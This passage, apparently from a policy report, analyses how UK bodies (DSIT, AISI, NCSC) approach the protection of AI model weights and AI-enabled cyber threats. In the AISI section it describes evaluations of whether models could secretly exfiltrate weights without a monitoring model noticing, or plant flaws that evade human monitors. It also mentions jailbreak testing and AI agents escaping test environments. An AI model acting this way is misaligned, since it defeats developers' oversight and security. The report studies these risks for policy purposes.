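Official language became stronger within the year. In January, Cameron said that AI "does not transform the risk landscape in the near term". A foreword to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* describes AI as "transforming the cyber threat" and says criminals are already using it to increase the volume and impact of their attacks.

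## May 2024 to January 2025: the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, is a voluntary code for organisations that build AI systems, run them or control their data. Under its provision on model weights, 5.4.2, developers must "put proportionate protections in place" where the weights could be confidential. DSIT did not define "proportionate", so a developer could take it to mean in proportion to the weights' value to the company or to the damage a thief could do with them. For a model that is good at hacking, that value and that damage could differ greatly.

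### The call for views

DSIT published a draft of the Code for comment on 15 May 2024. In DSIT's *Letter to the Chair of the Communications and Digital Committee* (2024), sent two days earlier, the Technology Secretary told the House of Lords committee that comments would close after eight weeks, but DSIT allowed twelve, until 9 August. The department planned to finish the Code and then offer it to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard.

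The UK government limited the call for views to cyber security risks to AI, and left the risks that stem from AI to other teams. The NCSC's January forecast covered risks from AI but not risks to it, so neither document covered both the theft of a model and its later use in attacks. The call for views does cite the forecast, but to support a remark that AI helps organisations detect threats.

DSIT's own research came closer to connecting AI-enabled cyber threats with the protection of AI models. It found that weaknesses in AI systems could allow attackers to turn those systems into weapons, leading to cyber attacks and significant harm to users. DSIT did not apply this finding to stolen weights. Apart from a definition in the glossary, the draft mentions weights only in a note about importing other people's models. The note suggests scanning and isolating weight files, presumably because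 they can carry malicious code.

DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Many came from trade bodies, which spoke for several members. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the overall plan, 80% agreed with it, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Support for the twelve draft principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

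DSIT's summary of the responses records no comments on model weights. When DSIT asked whether it had missed any risks, 46% of 99 respondents said it had, and their explanations often concerned risks specific to AI security, including those associated with frontier AI. DSIT replied that it had already covered many of the risks people raised, and that quite a few were outside the scope of the Code. It did not list the risks, so readers cannot tell whether anyone raised the theft of a dangerous model.

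A minority of respondents wanted compulsory rules immediately. In the call for views, the government had said that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need binding measures, but that it should first understand the evidence better and build international agreement. A new government took office in July 2024 and promised a law for the handful of companies developing those systems. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, repeated the promise in his foreword to the response, as did a ministerial statement to Parliament. In the meantime, DSIT kept the Code voluntary.

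### From the draft to the final text

Respondents often asked for more detail. When DSIT asked whether the draft gave enough to improve security, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT described the 45% as a majority and gave it as one reason for not adding sub-provisions. The other was that it did not want the Code to be prescriptive. It put the detail in a separate Implementation Guide instead.

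However, DSIT added a few sub-provisions, including 5.4.2. It explained in a single sentence that the provision recognised the "potential confidentiality" of training data and model weights. DSIT wrote 5.4.2 after the consultation, so the 88% of respondents who supported principle 5, on protecting assets, had not seen it. DSIT tested the revised Code with contacts in industry and government but did not publish their comments.

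The thirteenth principle, on the end of a system's life, was also new. It covers what should happen when an organisation retires a model or passes it to someone else. DSIT added it because some respondents had asked for it and to match an international definition of the AI life cycle.

Some of the changes loosened requirements relevant to theft. The draft required developers to "adopt appropriate access controls" for their models. The final version requires them to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures", but that provision does not require them to implement those measures. A reasonable developer would assume that it should implement them, particularly as another provision requires it to have processes and tools for securing its assets.

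The draft also included a note, taken from the NCSC's guidelines, suggesting that organisations consider the effects on "wider society" if part of an AI system were compromised. This was the closest the draft came to considering the victims of attacks carried out with a stolen model. The final Code omits the note, although DSIT moved some explanatory material of this kind into the Guide.

Other requirements became stricter. Developers who supply parts of a model to others must now publish hashes, short digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed. The draft had only recommended documenting them. Hashes help customers spot a model that someone has tampered with, but they don't prevent theft.

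### How the Code works

DSIT assigned duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt AI models and systems, System Operators deploy them, and Data Custodians control the data that the models and systems depend on. A company that trains a model and uses it internally is both a Developer and a System Operator. The code also defines End-users and Affected Entities, mainly as groups for the other three to protect.

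"Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as in a technical standard. The Code is voluntary, but DSIT expects organisations that adopt it to meet every "shall". They can ignore a "should" and still claim to follow the Code. DSIT also expects them to use its separate code for software, which covers more general security.

The principles follow the life of an AI system through five phases.

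| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Train staff on AI security threats. 2. Design for security as well as performance. 3. Assess threats and manage risks. 4. Make human oversight possible. |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets. 6. Secure infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
| Deployment | 10. Tell users how the system handles their data and how to use it safely. |
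| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models securely. |

### The provisions that bear on model theft

Most of the relevant duties are in principles 5 and 6. Under 5.2, organisations must be able to track their AI assets, check that they are authentic, manage versions and keep them secure. Under 5.4, they must protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. DSIT's examples of sensitive data are training and test data, so 5.4 alone does not clearly cover model weights.

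Provision 5.4.2 fills this gap for weights that "could be confidential", a condition that almost any unpublished model would meet. But confidentiality is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A company's model for predicting sales may be highly confidential but useless to a hacker, and 5.4.2 stops applying to a model that is good at hacking once its developer publishes the weights.

Under provision 6.1, organisations must review who has access to their models, data and training processes. Under provision 6.3, developers must develop and tune models in dedicated environments, with technical controls that keep these environments separate and give each person only the access their work requires. These controls would make it harder for an intruder who breaks into an ordinary office computer to reach the model weights, but DSIT's stated reason for the separation was to keep non-public training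 data out of other environments.

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Provision 6.2 requires developers who offer outside access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model, to have controls against such attacks. DSIT gives the example of limiting how often each user can send requests. Provision 9.4 recommends, but does not require, that developers also check that the model's answers do not reveal non-public details of how it works or what data it learned from.

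Under Principle 13, an organisation that decommissions a model must "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". This matters because anyone with a copy of a retired model can still use it. The wording does not mention weights, though "applicable data" could include them. A developer that keeps old weights for research or as a backup has another copy to guard.

### What the Implementation Guide adds

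DSIT commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version. The Guide shows how four imaginary organisations might meet each provision of the Code. One builds a chatbot on another company's model, one runs a fraud detection system, and one is a small developer of an openly available language model. The fourth, the closest to a frontier developer, is a technology company that trains a large model for text, audio and images and sells access to it. The Guide calls this scenario "LLM Platform" (LLM stands for large language model).

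Sotiropoulos suggests four main protections for this company's weights:

- **Isolated storage.** The company keeps the weights in a dedicated enclave, a closed-off part of its computer systems. This advice comes from *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance by American and allied cyber agencies.
- **Encryption.** The company encrypts model files and training data in storage, uses encrypted connections to transmit training data, and periodically checks its settings against an international security standard.
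- **Role-based access.** Only essential staff and approved automated processes can reach sensitive files, and staff need more than a password to log in.
- **Alerts.** Monitoring software warns the company of unusual patterns of access or unauthorised attempts.

The enclave appears under 5.2, and the other three measures appear under 5.4. Sotiropoulos wrote no separate controls for 5.4.2 and referred readers back to 5.4. Encryption, role-based access and alerts are sensible protections for weights, but an organisation would use the same ones for a customer database.

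Sotiropoulos also suggests an alert for unusually large downloads, which could reveal someone copying data out. He includes it in the small developer's scenario but not in the LLM Platform scenario. The alert would be at least as useful to a frontier developer, and would complement a limit on outgoing data like Anthropic's.

For 5.4.2, the Guide lists the risks of unauthorised access, intellectual property theft, exposure of confidential information, data breaches and failure to comply with regulations. These would mainly harm the developer, or people whose information is in the training data. The list does not include attacks on others by someone running the stolen model. Elsewhere in the Guide, Sotiropoulos classifies model theft as a privacy attack.

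He puts the misuse of AI models outside the Guide's scope, but writes that its measures should still make misuse less likely, including in cyber attacks. His examples include limits on how often people can use a model, records of what they do with it, and monitoring for prohibited uses. None of these would work on a stolen copy of the model. He also lists access control, which could prevent the theft, but he does not discuss this use.

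The Guide's advice on recovering from incidents does mention "weaponisation" of language models. In its examples, an attacker takes over an organisation's chatbot to spread misinformation or make fake images. The organisation can respond by shutting the chatbot down or restoring a clean version, but neither would affect a stolen copy of the model.

Developers do not have to use any of these measures. Sotiropoulos presents them as examples and says that organisations can meet the Code by other means. An LLM company with no enclave could therefore still follow the Code if it secured its weights in some other way.

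### An example: an unreleased model that is good at hacking

Suppose a company has trained but not released a model that can find and exploit zero-days in widely used software. Only its own researchers use the model, and the company wants to follow the Code.

A company that develops an AI model is within the Code's scope as a Developer, and it is also a System Operator if it runs the model in-house. DSIT excluded academics whose research systems will never be deployed, so a university group with an equally capable research model would fall outside the Code, even though its weights would be just as useful to someone who stole them.

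The company would have to do at least the following to protect the model:

1. Train its staff on AI security threats (1.1).
2. Document the security risks of the model, analyse the threats to it and manage them (2.1 and 3.1).
3. Keep an inventory of its assets, with the means to track and secure them (5.1 and 5.2).
4. Protect sensitive data against unauthorised access, and put proportionate protections around the weights (5.4 and 5.4.2).
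5. Review its access controls and identify suitable measures (6.1).
6. Use a separate environment for development, in which people have only the access they need (6.3).
7. Write, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and recovering from them (6.5).

A company following the Code would not have to test how good its model is at hacking. Provision 9.1 covers security testing of models that a developer releases to operators or users, and the purpose of that testing is to find weaknesses in the model, not to measure its abilities. The company could therefore choose protections for the model's weights without knowing how dangerous the model was. The Code also does not require the company to tell the government if someone steals the weights.

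Suppose the company encrypts the weights, but 300 researchers can open them with a password and a code from their phones. Monitoring software records unusual access, but nobody reads the alerts until the next working day. An intruder who took over one researcher's account on a Friday evening might have the whole weekend to copy the files.

Whether this protection is "proportionate" depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose it could buy a stricter system for £10 million a year, which would reduce the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the company £100 million and the victims of later attacks £2 billion. The figures are invented, but they show how the two readings differ:

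- Counting only its own losses, the company would save an average of 4% of £100 million, or £4 million a year. The stricter system costs more than that, so the company could call it disproportionate.
- Counting everyone's losses, the saving would be 4% of £2.1 billion, or £84 million a year. The stricter system would be well worth its price.

The Code somewhat supports the company's narrower reading. Under 3.1.3, System Operators must consider several factors when they choose controls, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This refers only to the risk that the company is willing to bear. DSIT's use of confidentiality as the test in 5.4.2 also supports this reading.

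A developer that analysed its threats carefully might still conclude that the stricter system is justified. States and criminals are more likely to try to steal a model that can find zero-days than an ordinary model. If that raised the annual chance of theft to 15% under the existing system and 3% under the stricter one, the stricter system would save the company itself £12 million on average and would be worth buying even on the narrow reading. The model's abilities can therefore affect what is proportionate under the Code, but only by making theft more likely, because the £2 billion of harm to others still does not count.

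A company that left unencrypted weights on a drive open to all its staff, most of whom had no reason to have access, would plainly break provisions 5.4.2 and 6.3. The company can choose any level of protection between that and security strong enough to stop an intelligence agency. The Guide does not explain how to check whether an organisation has met a provision, because Sotiropoulos left that to standards bodies and the certification industry. DSIT had also decided against creating its own certification scheme, because it wanted industry to lead one after countries had agreed on the requirements.

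### RAND's security levels

RAND proposed a more precise way to describe the protection of weights in 2024. It set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations or others of similar ability.
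5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations.

The company in the example might reach the second level but probably not the third, because any dishonest employee among the 300 could copy the weights, and a criminal group could try to take over an employee's account. Under the Code it could still describe its protection as proportionate. If it used RAND's scale, it would at least have to say which attackers it expected to stop, and outside experts could then test the claim.

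The LLM Platform measures in the Guide do not correspond to any one level. Sotiropoulos's description fits both an enclave that dozens of staff can enter from their laptops and one on a separate network in a guarded building, but the two would stop very different attackers.

RAND's levels measure the strength of protection but do not determine how much a given model needs. To make protection depend on capability, DSIT would also have needed a rule connecting the two. It could have required, for instance, protection at the third level or above for any model able to find and exploit zero-days without expert help. Such a rule would be difficult to apply, because tests can underestimate what a model can do and developers would argue about the threshold. Protection against states is also expensive and can slow research. Even so, the rule would have given developers a specific standard to meet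 and let the government see who fell short.

### The case for a general baseline

DSIT wanted the Code to suit firms of all sizes, and its research supported that aim. In a survey of 350 British businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI and 13% were unsure. According to the government's call for views, 39% did not expect AI companies to build any particular security features into their products, and a third were unsure. Many of these firms had not taken basic precautions, and they were more likely to be harmed by a chatbot leaking customer data than by a foreign state stealing model weights.

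A separate assessment for DSIT found that different AI technologies had broadly similar weaknesses, which supports having one set of basic requirements. General wording also allows small organisations to do less. Under the Guide, for example, a small developer can send its suppliers a simple checklist and ask open-source volunteers to help test its model. If DSIT had required every developer to keep out intelligence agencies, most small firms would have ignored the Code.

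Even with this flexibility, 62% of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost expected financial or other consequences from the Code, though very few gave figures. DSIT replied that good security costs less than a successful attack. That may well be true of an attack on a customer database, but the company in the example above could reasonably disagree if it counted only its own losses.

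DSIT based 5.4.2 on confidentiality alone, but the Code could have asked developers to consider what a thief might do with the weights and still served as a general baseline. Most small firms would have had little extra to do, because a shop that uses another company's chatbot has no weights to protect, and a small developer's model is seldom much use to hackers. DSIT already knew of the risk, having warned in 2023 that a bad actor could obtain the weights of a dangerous model.

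DSIT could answer that stricter duties on frontier developers belonged in the promised law. The Code also applies to frontier AI, but as a minimum that Parliament could add to. This division is reasonable if the law follows. In his January 2025 foreword, Kyle gave no date for the law and did not say whether it would cover the theft of model weights.

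## February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, two weeks after DSIT published the Code, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the new name reflected: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

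Kyle also created a criminal misuse team inside AISI to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Among other subjects, the team would study the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI, and would build on the NCSC's expertise.

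The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle wrote that DSIT was dealing with those subjects in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI systems. He justified the change by saying that it matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He cited no survey or test results for either claim.

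### Did the institute's work change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". Ten days later, he told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

The institute had worked on bias, so "always" is too strong. In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, the UK government listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things it would test for. The AI Safety Institute (2024) then published an experiment in which its researchers invented teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, varied their sex and their parents' occupations, and asked a language model to recommend careers. For a teenager interested in French and history who had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and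 a historian 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

Bias was a small part of the programme, however. It belonged to one of four strands of work, and the institute planned to follow the experiment mainly with research on how AI affects people's minds and beliefs. This suggests the institute was already moving away from research on bias a year before Kyle's announcement.

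The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* sets out the programme after the change. AISI had published it by early May 2025, when the trade body techUK (2025) summarised it for its members. The table compares this agenda with the plans of 2023 and 2024.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Part of the misuse strand | Continues as "dual-use science" |
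| Cyber attacks | Part of the misuse strand | Continues, with more than 80 automated tests |
| Other crime | No separate strand | Separate team |
| Loss of control over AI | Separate strand | Continues, with further teams looking for solutions |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of the societal impacts strand | Separate strand |
| Effects on the economy and institutions | Part of the societal impacts strand | Separate strand, which AISI called new for 2025 |
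| Bias | Part of the societal impacts strand | Not among the six risk areas |

Kyle's "won't change" claim was therefore roughly right about weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, but wrong about bias. In his written statement, he kept loss of control within the institute's remit and cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

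The AI Security Institute (AISI) set up a fund offering academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each, which it described in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. It also ran the Alignment Project, which funds research on preventing harm from AI systems that do not do what people intend. In April 2026 AISI published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The sycophancy research suggests that the institute's concerns extended beyond crime and defence.

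The criminal misuse team took shape more slowly than the announcement implied. AISI was still advertising for someone to lead this work when it published *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, part of a hiring drive that UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) covered in July. The research agenda described combating child sexual abuse material as an "emerging area" that AISI was exploring, although Kyle had made it one of the team's main subjects in February.

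By then the team had at least one test. The team had written a large set of requests for help with crime, some openly harmful and some with legitimate uses, and put them to several models. Another language model sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The test measures how readily a model complies, but not whether its answers would make anyone more capable of committing crimes. AISI planned separate experiments to compare people who had a model with people who had only internet search.

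Staffing and budgets are weaker evidence of the institute's focus, because the totals don't show how it divided the money between subjects. The institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by 2026. The government promised it an additional £120 million before the October 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

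### The critics and the chair's answer

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, quoted in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, accepted that governments must deal with threats to national security. But he was "deeply concerned" by the removal, and he thought the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment still needed attention. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report had found that AI can amplify social and political biases. Kyle relied on the same report ten days later, but only for its warning about the models themselves.

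Birtwhistle also linked the new name to the government's decision, a few days earlier, not to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 60 countries had endorsed the declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, though the United States had also refused. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treated the UK's refusal as the first sign of a new strategy, but overstated the change by reporting that the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats.

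AISI's research agenda addresses part of Birtwhistle's criticism by including threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, but it still omits bias. Kyle said that DSIT would handle bias elsewhere. His answer is only partly convincing, because AISI could test models before their release, and a scheme that supports research on fairness does not provide access to unreleased models.

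Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating the risks of using frontier AI in defence, including flaws that attackers could exploit and sensitive training data that they could extract. But she feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", though Kyle had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the new name.

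AISI can answer the first part of this, because it has said since 2024 that its tests do not certify any system as safe. It has no equally good answer on independence, because it needs the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests, and a harsh public report might make a company less willing to share its next model.

In the press release, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security". The early plans support his account of its priorities, since chemical, biological and cyber misuse were among the first things the institute tested. But Birtwhistle's complaint was about the institute's non-security work, which Hogarth did not mention.

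### Does AISI check how developers guard their weights?

Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the public from harm done with AI, not protecting AI models from theft. He did not mention model weights or ask developers to guard their models in his press release, letter or written statement.

The UK government had gone further in the institute's founding paper. It warned that determined attackers could take advantage of "insecure model weights", and planned for the institute to study the "adequacy of cybersecurity measures" around AI systems. The institute's methods were to include realistic attacks on whole systems. This remit was wide enough to include examining how well a developer protected its weights.

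By February 2024 the institute was describing this strand more narrowly, as testing the "safety components" of AI systems against attempts to get round them. The narrowing therefore came before the change of name a year later, which did not reverse it. The UK government also told a parliamentary committee that the institute would deal with risks from the use of AI, and left the security of models to DSIT's cyber security programme.

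Weights do appear in the research agenda, mostly as something that an AI system might steal. AISI had built a test of whether a model could secretly copy a model's weights out of a computer system while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. It planned to test two more abilities:

- whether a model could plant flaws in a developer's code that would weaken the protection of its weights, without human monitors catching it;
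- whether a model could break into a developer's systems and take the weights, possibly using mock networks with different levels of security.

AISI has also built practice environments that closely imitate the code and infrastructure of leading developers, and uses them to test ways of stopping a model from stealing weights. If a model fails to steal weights in such an environment, that is evidence about both the model and the defences AISI gave the mock network. A real company might have weaker defences, or employees who ignore the rules. The tests also do not cover bribery by a human thief.

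AISI's tests of safeguards also concern misuse. Its staff try to make models answer requests they should refuse, and it reported in December 2025 that this had become harder. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules for all kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. That is good news about models that run on their developers' computers, but it is little guide to how long the safeguards on a stolen copy would last, since a thief could train them away.

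In its published work, AISI measures what models can do and how well their safeguards resist misuse, but does not audit how any named developer secures its weights. It may do more in private, since it says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. The closest public work to such an audit is its joint research with DSIT and the NCSC on protecting weights. The government's call for information of 29 January 2026 asked industry and academics about current capabilities, practical constraints and ideas for pilots, but did not ask frontier developers to open their existing defences to inspection.

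AISI has reasons to leave audits to others. The NCSC knows more about defending networks, and a company that lets a tester query its model may be much less willing to let officials examine its internal systems. Every outsider with detailed knowledge of those systems is also a possible source of leaks. Even so, if a model's protection is to be proportionate to its capability, someone has to compare the two. If AISI found that an unreleased model could discover zero-days in hospital software, it would know better than anyone else in government why that model needed strong protection, but it would have no published procedure for checking whether the model had it.

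### Access without a right to it

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill and, as events in September 2026 made clear, on the American government's.

When Kyle announced the new name, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would continue to work closely with the institute. AISI missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time when the company released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month.

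Later in September, the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI regained access after 17 days, though British ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described the outcome as a win for the Prime Minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more careful, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

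A right of access in British law would have had limited use here. Parliament could fine a company that sold an untested model in Britain, but it could not stop the White House from asking an American company to hold that model back. A company facing both pressures might delay its British release.

AISI cannot require a fix either, so developers decide what to do about the weaknesses it reports. They have often had good reasons to act on such findings, because a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon embarrasses its developer, and any journalist can reproduce the failure. Outsiders cannot see that weights are poorly protected until someone steals them, and perhaps not even then, so a developer that ignored a warning about this would face less pressure.

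In his foreword of January 2025, Kyle wrote that the promised law on the most powerful AI systems would "strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute". The following month, he did not mention the law in any of his three texts about the institute's new name. In August 2026, Narayan still said only that he would look at regulation to force testing before deployment if it seemed the right way to keep the public safe.

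MPs found the same weaknesses that November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's expertise but concluded that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe. The committee wanted a separate regulator with powers to demand independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit deployment, while AISI supplied the technical evidence. None of the ten gaps the committee identified in British safeguards is specifically about the theft of model weights. The closest is the lack of controls on training, internal use and containment. A regulator could interpret this gap as covering theft, though the committee's main examples of failed containment were AI agents that had broken out of test environments.

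## May 2025: the second NCSC assessment, looking to 2027

The NCSC published its second forecast of how AI would affect cyber attacks on 7 May 2025. In January 2024 it had expected attackers to gain most from better phishing. It now judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The new forecast also covered the security of AI systems, which the first had left out. Although that subject includes the theft of models, the NCSC did not mention model weights.

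In *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, McFadden (2025), then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, told the NCSC's annual conference in Manchester that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". Serious cyber incidents had just hit Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods, and the number of the most severe attacks reported to the NCSC had tripled in a year, to 12. McFadden did not attribute either the retail incidents or the rise to AI.

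Four of the NCSC's six key judgements use only the term "almost certain", which on the probability yardstick means about 95% or more. Some are so broad that they could hardly be wrong, such as the judgement that AI will continue to make parts of a break-in more efficient. The NCSC also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which means a probability of about 55% to 75%. In January 2024 it had assumed that no breakthrough would occur. It dropped that assumption in 2025 but did not say which of its judgements a surprise would undermine.

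### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Finding flaws in a program's code or configuration and writing exploits for them have traditionally taken skilled people a lot of time. The NCSC judged it almost certain that attackers were already using AI to help with both.

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what flaw an update fixed, then write an exploit for systems still running the old version. The NCSC reported that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days. In January 2024 it had judged it highly likely that AI would make it harder for defenders to update in time, and it now judged this almost certain.

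Suppose attackers have a working exploit five days after an update appears. An organisation that installs updates in six days is exposed for one day, and one that takes 30 days is exposed for 25. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, these periods become five days and 29 days. The faster organisation's exposure grows fivefold, while the slower one's grows by only 16% because it was already exposed for most of the month. The faster organisation can get back to one day of exposure if it installs updates in two days, perhaps with the help of AI.

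The NCSC thought it highly likely that faster exploitation of known flaws would add to the threat to critical national infrastructure and its suppliers. It was most concerned about poorly secured operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power switches. Operators often cannot update these computers quickly, because doing so may mean stopping the equipment.

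The NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would make some attackers better at finding and exploiting zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet, so installing updates promptly does not protect against them. It expected this improvement only among skilled attackers who could fine-tune a model or build their own "sovereign" AI system for the purpose. It did not estimate how many more zero-days they would find.

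The NCSC was more cautious about the consequences. It saw only a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lagged. It did not explain the difference, but caution is reasonable because a zero-day is useful only against systems that run the flawed software, and an attacker who gets in may still have to pass other barriers to reach anything critical.

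AI also helps defenders. Software companies can use it to find flaws in their own code before attackers do, and system owners can use it to secure their networks. But the NCSC saw only a remote chance, at most about 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It concluded that a "digital divide" would almost certainly separate systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats from a large proportion that were more vulnerable.

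This conclusion does not follow from the lack of universal access alone. If 98% of organisations had AI for defence, access would not be universal, but few would be without it. The divide is more plausible given slow updating and old equipment, which AI tools cannot quickly fix. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC kept the idea in its 2026 annual review, where it expected well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI.

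### How much of an attack AI would automate

The NCSC judged it unlikely, meaning a chance of about 25% to 35%, that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. In such an attack, AI would carry out every stage against a well-defended target without human help. In the next sentence of the assessment, the NCSC is firmer, stating without any probability term that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

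The judgement is also narrow. An AI that broke into a badly protected network by itself would not disprove it, because the attack might not count as advanced. An advanced attack in which a person stepped in once to choose a target would not disprove it either. A hospital would suffer much the same damage in both cases, so "unlikely" does not mean that automation was a distant problem. AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 later tested this judgement.

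The NCSC expected a good deal of partial automation. It judged that skilled attackers would almost certainly keep experimenting with this, for example to identify and exploit flaws, or to change their malware and the servers behind it quickly enough to avoid detection. The NCSC considered it highly likely that by 2027 they would be using automation to evade defenders and attack more targets. It thought this would make attackers harder to identify and track unless defenders had effective AI.

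### Who would have capable AI

According to the NCSC, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations in the near term, because they had the necessary investment, training data and expertise. It judged that most other groups would almost certainly concentrate on using or adapting commercial and open-source models. The NCSC used "open-source" for models that are free to download, which usually means open-weight models.

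The NCSC thought companies that sell hacking tools and services would almost certainly add AI to their products. It thought skilled criminals were highly likely to try to get round the safeguards on AI models and on AI-enabled tools for penetration testing, in which companies pay to have their own systems attacked to find weaknesses. The criminals would then sell the results "as a service". Their customers would include novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists, who would become better at gathering information and disrupting systems, though from a low base.

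The assessment is not entirely consistent about how scarce the best capabilities would be. The NCSC included attackers who could fine-tune a model among those likely to get better at finding zero-days. That group is wider than the highly capable states, because fine-tuning an existing model is within reach of an established criminal group. It is much cheaper than building a frontier model, which takes an enormous investment. The NCSC did not say how far a fine-tuned public model would fall short of one a state had built for the purpose.

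### What changed between the two assessments

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main use of AI | Social engineering, especially phishing | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Who benefits | Novices gain most in phishing; sophisticated uses highly likely limited to groups with data, expertise and money | Only highly capable states can use AI's full potential; most others adapt commercial and open-source models |
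| Automation | No forecast for whole attacks; exploits and malware still need human experts | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely; automation to evade detection and attack at scale highly likely |
| Spread of tools | Almost certain that capable groups will sell AI tools | Highly likely that AI tools will give more states and groups the ability to break in |
| Security of AI systems | Left out | Almost certain that wider use of AI gives attackers more to attack |

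The first row shows the largest change. In January 2024 the NCSC saw only a realistic possibility that AI would improve the malware and exploits of highly capable states, and expected any gain to be "limited". Fifteen months later it judged it highly likely that attackers with the right skills would make gains with zero-days. The two judgements cover different periods and slightly different groups, so comparing them does not show exactly how far the NCSC's view changed. The NCSC did not say what evidence had persuaded it.

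The NCSC kept parts of its earlier forecast. It still expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, and novices to depend on tools made by others. It did not repeat the table rating the uplift for each class of attacker at each stage of an attack, so readers cannot check whether it had raised its rating for, say, organised criminals who write their own exploits.

### What the NCSC said about AI developers

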